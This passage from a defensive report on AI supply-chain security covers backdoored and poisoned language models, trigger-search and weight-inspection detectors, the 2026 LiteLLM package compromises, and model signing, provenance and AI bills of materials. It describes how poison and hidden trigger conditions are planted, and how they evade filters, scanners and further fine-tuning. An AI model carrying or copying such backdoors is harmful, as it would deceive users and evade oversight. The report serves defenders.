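An attacker can also alter what users see without changing the weights or the training data. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) demonstrates this with two files that often accompany a model. One is a *wrapper*, a program that prepares the prompt and formats the reply, and the other is a settings file that the wrapper reads. The wrapper contains a hidden marker and the settings file contains hashes. When the application runs, the wrapper checks the marker and its own text against the hashes and, if they match, changes the reply after the model has written it. Replacing either file with a clean copy restores normal replies.

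Versions that put the whole condition in one file were easy to spot. Splitting the condition across files made inspecting each file alone much less useful. On the five models in the main test, the altered output appeared in 91 to 100% of cases without defences and in 68 to 82% with any one of four defences. One of these defences was a signature that covered the model and software packages but not the wrapper and settings. Signing the complete bundle blocks the attack if the signer is honest.

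The researchers used harmless changes, such as an added banner. Their attack also requires a secret key in the environment where the wrapper runs, which an outsider might struggle to put there. But tests on the model alone could never reveal this attack, so the travel company needs to test the assistant as customers will use it, with the same wrapper and settings.

### Filtering the training data

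Removing poisoned documents before training would prevent the problem, but a filter has to catch nearly all of them. If 250 are enough for an attack and the filter removes 90%, the attacker can plant 2,500 and 250 will remain.

Filters also work best on text that looks odd. Some developers have a language model rewrite the training text. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims. Hu and colleagues compared poison that imitated conversations with poison that stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose, such as technical notes. With the file-path trigger, the prose succeeded 92.7% of the time and the imitation conversations only 3.2%. A filter that looks for fake conversations would therefore remove the less effective kind of poison.

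Graf and colleagues suggest treating a page's comments separately from its main text and checking what has changed between crawls. The travel company can't do this for a base model that someone else trained, but it can review its own fine-tuning examples and record who wrote each reply (a later section covers dataset provenance).

### Searching for the trigger

A defender who has only the finished model can try to recover the trigger from it. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began funding work on this in 2020 through its TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report, concludes that trigger search was arguably the programme's most successful method but required a lot of computation. It describes large language models as an unsolved problem and traditional detection methods as infeasible for them, because there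 are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea rather than a fixed phrase.

Microsoft's newer scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), uses the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. It first gets the model to repeat some of what it memorised, then picks out suspicious phrases and tests whether each one has the effects of a trigger. For example, the model may focus on the phrase regardless of the rest of the prompt, or its output may become unusually predictable. An approximate match can be enough, since part of a trigger often activates the backdoor.

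The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). That clean sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5.5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 of them (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). Microsoft also warns that the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Backdoors triggered by a topic may leak very little. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a model with a Harry Potter backdoor freely generated 512 outputs, and only one was related to the backdoor.

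In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights and assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to look for. Three methods that adjust a prompt step by step to provoke that behaviour never found the planted trigger. They instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, meaning text that gets around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Trying about 24,000 candidates one at a time did find the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list. A real defender would have to guess it, and 24,000 tokens can form 576 million two-token phrases.

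### Inspecting weights and internal activity

Inspecting a model's weights avoids having to guess which input triggers a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a statistic that identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, without running the model. Both models tested were small, and its overall ranking could fail when the attacker had trained the model to hide the signal. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* combines weight analysis with other tests. It labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored. It rated the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models, so a buyer could use the scanner to reject a model but not to confirm that one is clean.

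Other tools monitor a model's internal activity as it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers that detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This kind of monitoring works without advance knowledge of the trigger. But an attacker who knows about the monitoring could train the backdoor to evade it, and the results may not hold for other models.

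Detecting a trigger inside the model is also different from disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched language when they saw a trigger. Some patterns of activity distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing some other patterns prevented the switch. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the situation that triggers a known bad behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

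### Training the backdoor away

Further training on clean data often weakens a backdoor without removing it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a standard backdoor in an agent worked every time at first. After clean fine-tuning, it still worked in 40% of triggered tests on a model with 7 billion weights and 49% on one with 3 billion. After reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, the figures were 44% and 55%. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor barely changed after the first round of fine-tuning. The travel company therefore can't expect its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a poisoned base model.

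Some methods target backdoors more directly. One of them, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's internal activity and trains it to behave well anyway. It improved backdoor removal in the models that *Compositional Threat Analysis* discusses, even when the defender didn't know the trigger. But Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be sure that nothing remains.

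Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking what an agent does before its actions take effect. For the travel company, an ordinary program could confirm that a booking belongs to the customer in the conversation before the assistant cancels it, and staff could approve unusual refunds. Those checks would work regardless of the trigger, but they wouldn't stop a backdoor that only makes the assistant give customers false information.

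## Compromised packages and release pipelines

A program that checks bookings before the assistant changes them is ordinary software, built from packages like the rest of the assistant's code. A malicious package doesn't depend on the model doing anything, because its code runs directly on the travel company's servers. In March and October 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the gateway package mentioned earlier, which is an attractive target because it holds provider keys. LiteLLM, the company that develops the package, published detailed accounts of both attacks.

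### How a package manager chooses what to install

Suppose the travel company's project file lists LiteLLM without a version number. Its package manager, pip, looks up the available versions on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python. It normally picks the newest stable version, reads that version's list of requirements, and repeats the process for each package on the list. If two packages need incompatible versions of a third, pip tries older versions until they are all compatible. Then it downloads and installs the files.

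A company can install LiteLLM without requesting it, because other AI tools depend on it. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* lists CrewAI, DSPy, MLflow and OpenHands among these tools.

PyPI makes a new version available as soon as the upload finishes, and relies on researchers and users to report malware afterwards. Build servers often reinstall packages each time they test or release software, so they can pick up a new version without anyone deciding to upgrade. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at about 1,700 installs a minute and estimates that 40 to 50% of them fetch the newest version.

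A company's risk depends on how often it installs new versions. October's malicious version was available on PyPI for about 103 minutes. A server that fetched the newest version once a day, at a random time, had about a 7% chance of getting it (103 ÷ 1,440 minutes), and one that fetched hourly was certain to get it.

Code in a package usually runs only when a program imports it, but Python also reads certain files every time it starts, and a package can add one. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that one of the March versions added such a file, and *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) found that the October version did too. Once either version was installed on a server, any Python program that started there also started the malware, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

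### March 2026: keys stolen through a security scanner

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner for known security flaws. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of it. Many teams run Trivy through an add-on for GitHub's build service, and BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also poisoned 75 of the add-on's 76 version labels. Teams that had chosen one of those 75 labels therefore got the malware too.

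LiteLLM's release pipeline ran the Trivy scanner without pinning its version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes two other weaknesses. Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and container image registries. Trivy could therefore read credentials it didn't need, and the attackers obtained them.

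On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing the release pipeline and leaving the source code unchanged. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled the company's. Users of the official container image were not affected because its build specified exact package versions.

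A mistake by the attackers helped expose them. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware started a new Python process, which started the malware again, and so on until an engineer's computer ran out of memory. The engineer traced the fault to LiteLLM and published the findings.

LiteLLM says the two versions were live for about 40 minutes, but PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, which blocked further downloads. PyPI's longer window is more plausible, given that it counted more than 119,000 downloads. That is about 780 a minute over 152 minutes, a little under half the normal rate for all versions. It would be nearly 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, well above the normal rate.

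The damage is harder to measure. *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) reports an August estimate by the security company CloudSEK that the attack had affected over 2,500 organisations and around 434,000 build pipelines. CloudSEK based its estimate on stolen data that the attackers had left in public. The number of pipelines is more than three times the number of downloads, so it must include pipelines that did not fetch the bad versions from PyPI.

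### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM had also built an experimental platform where AI agents wrote code and proposed changes to the company's GitHub repositories. The platform held a GitHub access token for this purpose. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explain that the token came from the GitHub organisation owner's account and carried all of the owner's permissions, though the agents needed only a small fraction of them.

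The table combines their account with the times in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026). The last column gives a control that would have stopped or hindered each step.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May | A configuration file containing the agent platform's master key went into a public repository. Staff replaced the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. | Block uploads that contain keys. Revoke any exposed key and confirm that it no longer works. |
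| 10 October | The attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the owner's GitHub token. | Give the platform its own account and a short-lived token that can only propose changes to named repositories. |
| 10 October, 22:11–22:12 | The attacker ran jobs on temporary branches (side copies of the code) and stole more credentials, including two engineers' tokens. | Give secrets only to jobs that run reviewed code. |
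| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker used the owner's token to override the rules protecting the release code, then pointed the pipeline at a lookalike repository. | Require a second person to change those rules, and alert staff to any change. |
| 21 October, 11:39–11:46 | The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI, followed by container images. | Require approval from an account the pipeline's jobs cannot reach. |
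| 21 October, 13:23 | PyPI quarantined the version. | Users could have avoided it by fixing an earlier version or waiting before upgrading. |

The leaked key remained valid for 136 days before the attacker used it. Overwriting the file didn't solve the problem, since anyone could already have copied the key. Two-factor login didn't help either. GitHub normally requires owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but not when the changes are made with the type of token the attacker had stolen.

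The attacker first tried to get the change to the release code approved in the normal way, and failed. The attacker then used the owner's token to force it through, which was more conspicuous, but nobody stopped the release in time. Minutes after publication, the attacker also deleted records of the pipeline's runs. Copying such records to a separate system as they are created would preserve them even if an intruder deleted the originals.

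LiteLLM normally required a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. Earlier that week, it had relaxed this rule to release fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release between them. Two approvals offer little protection if one intruder can steal both engineers' tokens from the same pipeline. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would also have let the attacker remove the stricter rule. Keeping that rule might therefore have exposed the attack without preventing it.

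A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the malicious version at 12:06. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00. This time the official container images were also malicious, and the company finished removing or replacing them at 14:20. Ten days after the attack, Neely (2026) noted in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that nobody knew how many systems had installed the malicious version.

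### Why the March hardening did not help

After March, LiteLLM paused its releases and rebuilt the pipeline. It separated testing, security scans and publishing, pinned the versions of the tools the pipeline used, and began signing container images. PyPI reports that it also adopted Trusted Publishers, which gives an approved release workflow a short-lived token from the registry in place of a stored password. These measures made it harder for a compromised tool to steal publishing credentials, or for a thief to publish from outside the approved workflow.

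In October, in LiteLLM's words, its "own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version, so the attacker didn't need to publish it from elsewhere. The attacker used the owner's powers over the pipeline to change where it got its code. Short-lived publishing tokens can't prevent such an attack, because the request still comes from the approved workflow. The signature didn't help users either, because it showed only that LiteLLM's pipeline had signed the release.

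The hardening was also incomplete. Dholakia and Jaff had set a goal in March of keeping fewer secrets in the pipeline, yet in October a job on a temporary branch could still obtain two engineers' personal tokens. The agent platform was a separate system, and its unrestricted token gave an intruder a way around the new controls. Jensen and Wang say the incident strongly illustrates the danger of not replacing a key that may have leaked. In response, the company revoked every token for every internal system and outside service, even where it had no evidence that the attacker had reached them.

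### Fixing versions and checking hashes

The travel company can avoid unexpected upgrades with a *lock file*, which lists the exact version and hash of every package it installs, including indirect dependencies. The package manager then rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. A lock file made before either LiteLLM attack would have kept the malicious version out until somebody updated the lock file.

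Pinning a package's version without a hash gives weaker protection, because a maintainer can add files to an existing release. Pip chooses the file that best suits the computer, so a malicious file added to an old version could reach people who had pinned that version. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. This limits the problem but leaves recent releases exposed. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, a common command for listing installed packages, records versions but no hashes.

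The tools in the release pipeline need the same treatment, as the Trivy attack showed. For a GitHub Action, this means pinning it to a specific commit, as with a model from a hub.

Lock files need regular maintenance. A locked package receives no fixes until somebody updates the file, and an update made while a malicious version is available can lock in that version along with its valid hash. A small team cannot read the code in every update, so lock files work best when teams wait before adopting new versions.

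### Waiting before an upgrade

With a waiting period, often called a *dependency cooldown*, the package manager ignores versions published in the last few days. PyPI uses three days as its example, but even one day would have been enough for both LiteLLM attacks and the attack on Telnyx, another package compromised in March. The malicious Telnyx version stayed up for 3 hours 42 minutes.

However, people detected these attacks quickly. Malware that stayed inactive for a week could outlast a three-day wait. The method also relies on somebody else finding the problem, as Willison acknowledges. In March, an engineer who had installed the bad version found it. If every user waited, detection would depend more heavily on researchers and automated scans, which can examine a package without putting a real system at risk.

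The main drawback of waiting is that urgent security fixes arrive late. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, argue that AI agents have made this delay more dangerous, because a public fix can immediately show attackers how to exploit the flaw in systems that haven't installed the fix. A three-day wait would leave the travel company exposed during that period. PyPI therefore recommends combining the wait with a tool that looks for known vulnerabilities. Two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default.

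Since November, LiteLLM has distributed fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry before releasing them publicly. Teams with access can upgrade before attackers see the fix. Everyone else has to wait longer and remains vulnerable if an attacker finds the flaw independently. This matters now because on 23 November LiteLLM announced three to four weeks of security fixes following an outside review of its code.

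Waiting can also delay fixes for ordinary faults. FutureSearch, whose engineer first flagged the March attack, made a habit of staying a release or two behind on LiteLLM. It later deployed a version with a fault that affected its billing, although the developers had fixed it three weeks earlier. The company says its habit kept it from looking at the newer release. A fixed-length cooldown avoids this problem better than general caution because it ends automatically.

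### Narrow credentials and independent approval

A stolen credential that expires within minutes is of little use days later. If LiteLLM had published with such credentials in March, the attackers would have had to act while the compromised scanner was running. Narrow permissions matter as much. A token that could only propose changes would still have let October's attacker submit malicious code, but a person would have had to approve it.

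These restrictions take work to set up and maintain. Each automated job needs its own account and list of permissions, and it fails if the list omits a permission it needs. Trusted Publishers works with only four build and hosting services, so a project that publishes from anywhere else still needs a long-lived token. For projects that use Trusted Publishers, controlling access to their account on the build or hosting service becomes more important, as the October attack showed.

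The travel company could require a person to approve each release on a device that holds a key no pipeline job can read. It should also ensure that no single account can remove this requirement. Approval would slow releases, and the pressure to remove the delay is greatest when many urgent fixes are waiting. LiteLLM relaxed its own rule under this pressure. An emergency procedure that brings in a second approver with a separate device would preserve the protection, though the company would have to keep somebody available.

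Restricting access can also slow the response to an attack. LiteLLM's container images remained available for 57 minutes after PyPI quarantined the package, and Jensen and Wang say staff had to wake the people with access to the container registry. A separate emergency permission to withdraw releases, but not publish them, would reduce this delay.

### Depending on fewer packages

In May 2026 attackers compromised the official Python package of Mistral, a French developer of AI models. The security company Aikido discovered the attack on 11 May. It was part of a campaign that had hit more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages. The malware was in version 2.4.6 of Mistral's package and ran when a program imported the package.

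The malicious version of Mistral's package couldn't reach LiteLLM's users through LiteLLM. LiteLLM connects its users to Mistral's models, but it sends requests to Mistral directly with a general-purpose web library and never installs Mistral's package. A company that had installed the package separately, for its own code, was still at risk.

Removing a dependency protects against undetected attacks, which neither a lock file nor a waiting period can do reliably. It also leaves fewer updates to check. The travel company sends its hardest questions to only one commercial provider, so it could drop the gateway package and write a small program to call that provider directly.

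The company would have to keep up with changes in the provider's service, and LiteLLM's record suggests that this is difficult. In July 2026, a change in how LiteLLM passed on certain messages stopped Anthropic's models from reusing earlier work for some customers on Amazon's cloud service. The answers were still correct, so the fault was easy to miss, but those customers' daily spending doubled or tripled until it was fixed six days later. Much less could go wrong in a program for one provider, but the travel company would have to find and fix such faults itself. It would also need to replace any gateway features it relies on, such as spending limits and switching to another provider during an outage.

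## Signatures, provenance records and bills of materials

Even without a gateway package, the travel company depends on a base model, datasets and other software made by strangers. Publishers can supply records with these files. A signature shows who approved a file, *provenance* describes where the file came from and how it was made, and a *bill of materials* lists what a model or system contains.

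*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats every such record as a claim by a named party, such as that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, or that it reached a certain score on a test. A signed claim is called an *attestation*. Users first decide whether they trust the party and then check the signature. If the party turns out to have lied, users can stop accepting its claims.

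### Signing a model step by step

A published model usually consists of several files, such as weights, configuration and the rules for splitting text into tokens. The publisher takes the first four steps below, and the user takes the last.

1. **Hash every file.** The signing program computes a hash of each file. To save time, it can work on many files at once and split very large ones into portions.
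2. **List the hashes in a manifest.** The manifest pairs each file's name with its hash. The program arranges the list in a fixed order and layout, so the same files always give the same manifest. It can also compute a single root hash that stands for the whole model.
3. **Sign the manifest.** One signature covers the entire list. The program saves it in a separate file, so the method works with any model format.
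4. **Record the signature in a public log.** Anyone can read the log, so a publisher who monitors it can spot a signature that somebody else made in the publisher's name. Publishers who manage their own keys can skip this step.
5. **Verify before loading.** The user's program checks the signature and the signer's identity, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch means the check fails.

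Signing each file separately would be weaker, because an attacker could combine genuine weights with a genuine but outdated configuration file. The user's program should also reject any file that the manifest doesn't list. Otherwise an attacker could add a pickle file or a Python script without touching a signed file.

CoSAI advises publishers to sign a model as soon as training finishes, because an insider could alter the weights between training and publication. It advises users to verify the signature right after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it.

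### Stored keys and keyless signing

A publisher using a stored key signs every release with the same secret key. This is simple, but anyone who steals the key can sign malicious files until somebody notices. Users also need a genuine copy of the matching public key. LiteLLM told users to fetch its public key from its GitHub repository. An intruder with control of that repository, as the October attacker had, could replace the key.

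Keyless signing uses a key for only a few minutes. Sigstore is the main open-source system for it. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains that the signing program creates a new key and proves the signer's identity through an existing login, such as an email account or a particular GitHub workflow. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties the key to that identity for about ten minutes. The program signs the file and discards the key.

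Most users check the signature long after the certificate has expired, so they need evidence that the signing took place during the certificate's ten-minute validity period. An entry in Sigstore's public log or a timestamp from a trusted service can provide this evidence. Users also need to know which identity to expect, but they don't need a copy of the publisher's key.

Keyless signing, like short-lived publishing tokens, helps against thefts such as the one from LiteLLM's pipeline in March 2026, because a pipeline that uses it holds no long-lived signing key to steal.

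The method depends on shared services, so a fault in one can affect many projects at once. Chainguard found that Sigstore accepted a defective type of public key for which one fixed signature matched every file. Because of how Sigstore handled timestamps, an attacker who stole a single login token could have kept signing new files indefinitely. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November 2026, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. Users have to update their verification tools to get the fixes.

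Some critics also dislike relying on one central log. Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, doesn't consider this a major problem, because outsiders can monitor the log. Josefsson's larger complaint is that newer signing tools have abandoned the problem of distributing public keys, which the older PGP system at least tried to solve. Users of keyless signing face a similar problem, because they still have to learn from somewhere that a given email address or workflow belongs to the real publisher.

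### The OpenSSF specification and who uses it

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for model signatures in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that can cover weights, configuration and datasets together. The format works with stored keys, company certificates and keyless signing. A company can keep its internal models out of a public log by running a private copy of Sigstore.

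NVIDIA helped write the specification and is its most prominent user. It has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model hub, Kaggle, has also built in support, though a hub's support doesn't mean that every publisher on it signs. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released some time after version 1.0, still labelled the free signing tool "alpha", meaning early and subject to change.

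The travel company can sign its own models whether or not its suppliers do. Fine-tuning produces new weights or an adapter, which the base model's signature doesn't cover, so the company becomes a publisher itself. CoSAI recommends chaining signatures, so that each new model's record refers to the model it came from. The chain would also record exactly which base the company's adapter needs, which no package manager does. The serving program could then block the adapter from loading with a different base.

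### Build provenance and the SLSA levels

A signature doesn't describe how a publisher made a file. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa") is a framework for recording this for software and grading how far users can rely on the record. Its build levels run from 0 to 3:

- **Level 0** has no requirements.
- **Level 1** requires a provenance record that describes how the publisher built the package. This helps people find mistakes, but an attacker could easily forge it.
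- **Level 2** requires a hosted build service to run the build and sign the record, which makes later changes to the record detectable.
- **Level 3** also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key away from the steps that a project defines. A malicious tool running inside the build then can't forge the record.

None of these levels requires anyone to review the source code. LiteLLM planned to add SLSA provenance after the March attack, but even Level 3 might not have exposed the October release. The attacker made LiteLLM's release repository fetch the package's code from a lookalike repository. If the provenance had listed the lookalike, a user who accepted only code from the official repository would have rejected the release. But Level 3 doesn't require a complete list of everything a build downloads, so the provenance could have listed only the release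 repository and looked normal.

Comparing the release with the public source code would have worked better. Singh found that the October source archive matched a public commit except for five edited files. Four of the edits also appeared in LiteLLM's legitimate releases, so a strict comparison would have flagged those releases too. The fifth edit added one line to a build setting, which copied the malware into the packages that people install. The source archive didn't include the malware, so that line was the only trace of it there. The installable packages did list the three added files, none of which existed in the public repository.

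### What an attestation about training can establish

For a model, the equivalent of build provenance is a record of its training. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that this record list the exact versions of the datasets, training code and software, along with the training settings, hardware and hashes of the finished files. The signer binds the record to those hashes so that nobody can pass it off as a description of another model.

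Such a record establishes that a named party made these statements about these exact weights, but not that the statements are true, since a developer could leave out a dataset and sign the rest. Some research systems address this with special hardware. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) mentions Laminator, which produces hardware-backed records of a model's properties, and AICert, which ties the training settings and dataset hashes to the finished model. Users then have to trust the hardware and the training program, but depend less on the developer's word. Replaying the training, as with OPEN-1B, is another way to check the developer's statements.

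An accurate provenance record doesn't show that the data was safe. A dataset with 250 poisoned documents still has a valid hash. But if someone later finds the poison, developers can search the records for every model trained on that version of the dataset. This only works if the records identify the version, which an entry like "Public web data, 2026" doesn't do.

### What an AI bill of materials contains

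An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as ways to list ordinary software. CycloneDX describes a model as a component with an attached model card, a structured summary of its data, purpose and limits. SPDX 3.0 describes models and datasets as separate packages and links them with relationships such as "trained on".

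This is a shortened CycloneDX entry for an invented base model:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "version": 1,
  "components": [{
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "example-base-8b",
    "version": "4f1c9e2",
    "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/example-base-8b@4f1c9e2",
    "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9b2e..."}],
    "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "Apache-2.0"}}],
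    "modelCard": {
      "modelParameters": {
        "datasets": [{"type": "dataset", "name": "example-crawl-v3"}]
      },
      "considerations": {
        "technicalLimitations": ["Not tested on refund disputes"]
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The `purl` line gives the model's location and exact commit, and `hashes` identifies its contents. If someone finds poisoned text in `example-crawl-v3`, the travel company can search its lists for that name instead of asking each engineer what they used. In a proposal to the internet's main standards body, Sharif points out that the two formats record a model's origins without any cryptographic check. The publisher therefore needs to sign the list as well, or an attacker could edit it.

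### How complete and accurate these lists are

Most bills of materials generated from public information lack the details that matter most for security. Erfan and colleagues used a tool from the security group OWASP to generate them for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool gave them an average completeness score of 54.3 out of 100, and none scored above 68.7.

Even these scores are inflated, because a fifth of the points are for basic fields that every list contained, such as the format's name and the list's serial number. Only 73% of the lists gave a licence, 39% named any dataset, 17% mentioned technical limitations and 10% included a safety-risk assessment. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

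The tool may be responsible for some of the gaps. None of the lists had an entry for intended use or ethical considerations, although many model cards discuss these subjects, so the tool probably didn't recognise the text. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules may have affected the results. But publishers' habits matter too. Technical limitations were mentioned in 49% of the lists for models with both a linked research paper and a named dataset, compared with 7% for models with neither.

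A complete bill of materials can still contain errors, and Erfan and colleagues didn't check whether the entries were accurate. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) found that most studies of tool-generated software bills of materials report accuracy problems.

Developers can get a better bill of materials by generating it while they build the model. *AIGen* (2026) presents a tool that combines training records with text written by a language model. Its developers rated 91% of 124 entries as perfect or good, but they tested only eight small projects and graded the results themselves. This approach doesn't help with models from other developers. In a trial at a large software company, described in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), automated searches filled only 40% of the fields for such models.

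The travel company can therefore fill in some blank fields itself, such as the commit it downloaded and the hash of each file, and should ask the supplier about the rest. It knows its own fine-tuning data and software exactly, so that part of its list should have no gaps.

### Turning the records into a decision

Records prevent an attack only if somebody acts on them. Tan and colleagues propose a *promotion gate*, a program that examines each artefact before it can enter training, fine-tuning or deployment. Each artefact comes with the training record described above and a CycloneDX list of release claims. These claims cover its identity and format, any code it contains, scan results, basic test results, and the network and file access it needs.

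The gate first checks the file format and enforces safe loading. It then verifies any signatures and attestations, and scans the packages and model files. It can also use results from a tool that monitors how software behaves in an isolated environment, if the company has one. Finally, it allows, quarantines or blocks the artefact and records the reasons.

Suppose an engineer submits an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. The engineer could convert the model to a safer format or obtain a signed version. If the model tries to contact an unknown server during a test in an isolated environment, the gate blocks it.

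Approved artefacts still run with limited permissions, restricted network access and central logging. These controls matter because the gate can't reliably detect a backdoor in the weights, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge.

The design has no test results yet. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how much delay it adds, how many harmless artefacts it stops and how often staff make exceptions. The exception rate may matter most, because if few public models come with signed records, the gate will quarantine many of them, and busy engineers may start approving exceptions by habit. The travel company would also have to protect the gate's rules, since an intruder who can edit those rules can let anything through.

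### Four attacks compared

The table shows how each record performs if the travel company checks it properly. "Altered file" means somebody changed a file after its publisher signed it, either on the hub or on the way to the user.

| Record | Altered file | Impostor repository | Hijacked release pipeline | Poisoned dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Detects the change | Exposes the impostor if the user specifies the expected signer | Looks valid | Looks valid |
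| Build provenance | Detects the change | Exposes the impostor if the user requires the official source | May reveal an unexpected source | Gives no warning |
| Training attestation | Detects the change | Exposes the impostor if the user specifies the expected signer | May be missing or fail to match the released weights | Identifies affected models after somebody finds the poison |
| Bill of materials | Detects the change if the list is signed and includes hashes | Gives little protection, since an impostor can copy it | May list the malicious parts as normal | Identifies affected systems if it names the dataset |

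Signatures work best against altered files. An encrypted connection protects a file only in transit, so it doesn't help if the file is changed on disk or the hub serves an altered copy. A hash on the download page doesn't help if the attacker can also edit the page. A signature lets the user detect a change without having to trust the hub.

An impostor repository can carry a valid signature, because anyone can sign a file. A program that checks only whether the signature is valid would therefore approve the fake. The OpenSSF tool avoids this by having the user specify the signer's expected identity and the login service that confirms it. The travel company should get that identity from the developer's official website or a contract, not from the repository it is checking.

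LiteLLM reasonably expected signing to protect users from stolen publishing credentials, tampered registry files and moved version labels. The March attack was of this kind. Hopper (2026), in *LiteLLM Got Owned, and Your Dependencies Might Be Next*, noted that the March versions had no matching release on GitHub. A user who required a signature from the release pipeline would have rejected them, unless the attackers had also stolen the signing key.

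In October the attacker used LiteLLM's own pipeline, so the malicious container images had LiteLLM's genuine signature. LiteLLM says it replaced its signing key two days later and switched to keyless signing in November. Keyless signing wouldn't have stopped the October attack, because the certificate would have named the correct pipeline. An old signature stays valid after an attack is discovered, so users who still accept the old key need to block the malicious version by its hash.

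A model trained on a poisoned dataset can have a backdoor even when its provenance records and bill of materials are accurate. The defences against this are the data checks and limits on a model's actions described earlier.

### Why signing is still worth its cost

The October release is a good reason not to treat a signature as proof of safety, but signing is still worthwhile. Without signatures, an attacker can succeed by changing a file on a hub, stealing an upload password or tampering with a company's storage. If users check signatures, the attacker has to steal the publisher's key or take over its signing process. In October that meant overriding the repository's restrictions, which Jensen and Wang call the "noisier approach", and a well-monitored project could have noticed.

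Signing and verifying a model take little work or computing time. The OpenSSF tool signs a model with one command and verifies it with another. A model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, so a computer that hashes one gigabyte a second can check it in about 16 seconds. NVIDIA found it easy to add signing to its publishing process, though it has an interest in promoting a standard it helped create. Deciding which signers to trust, keeping that list current and handling failed checks take more work than signing.

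False reassurance is a more serious problem. Many practitioners relaxed when they saw the words "safe mode", and a "verified" badge could have the same effect. A clearer label would name the signer and state that the files haven't changed since signing.

The travel company would gain most by starting with its own models. It controls both the pipeline that signs the adapter and the server that loads it, so it can require a valid signature every time without waiting for any hub or supplier. An intruder who got into the company's model storage could still delete or copy the adapter, but the server would not load a modified one.

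## Exposed serving software and stolen credentials

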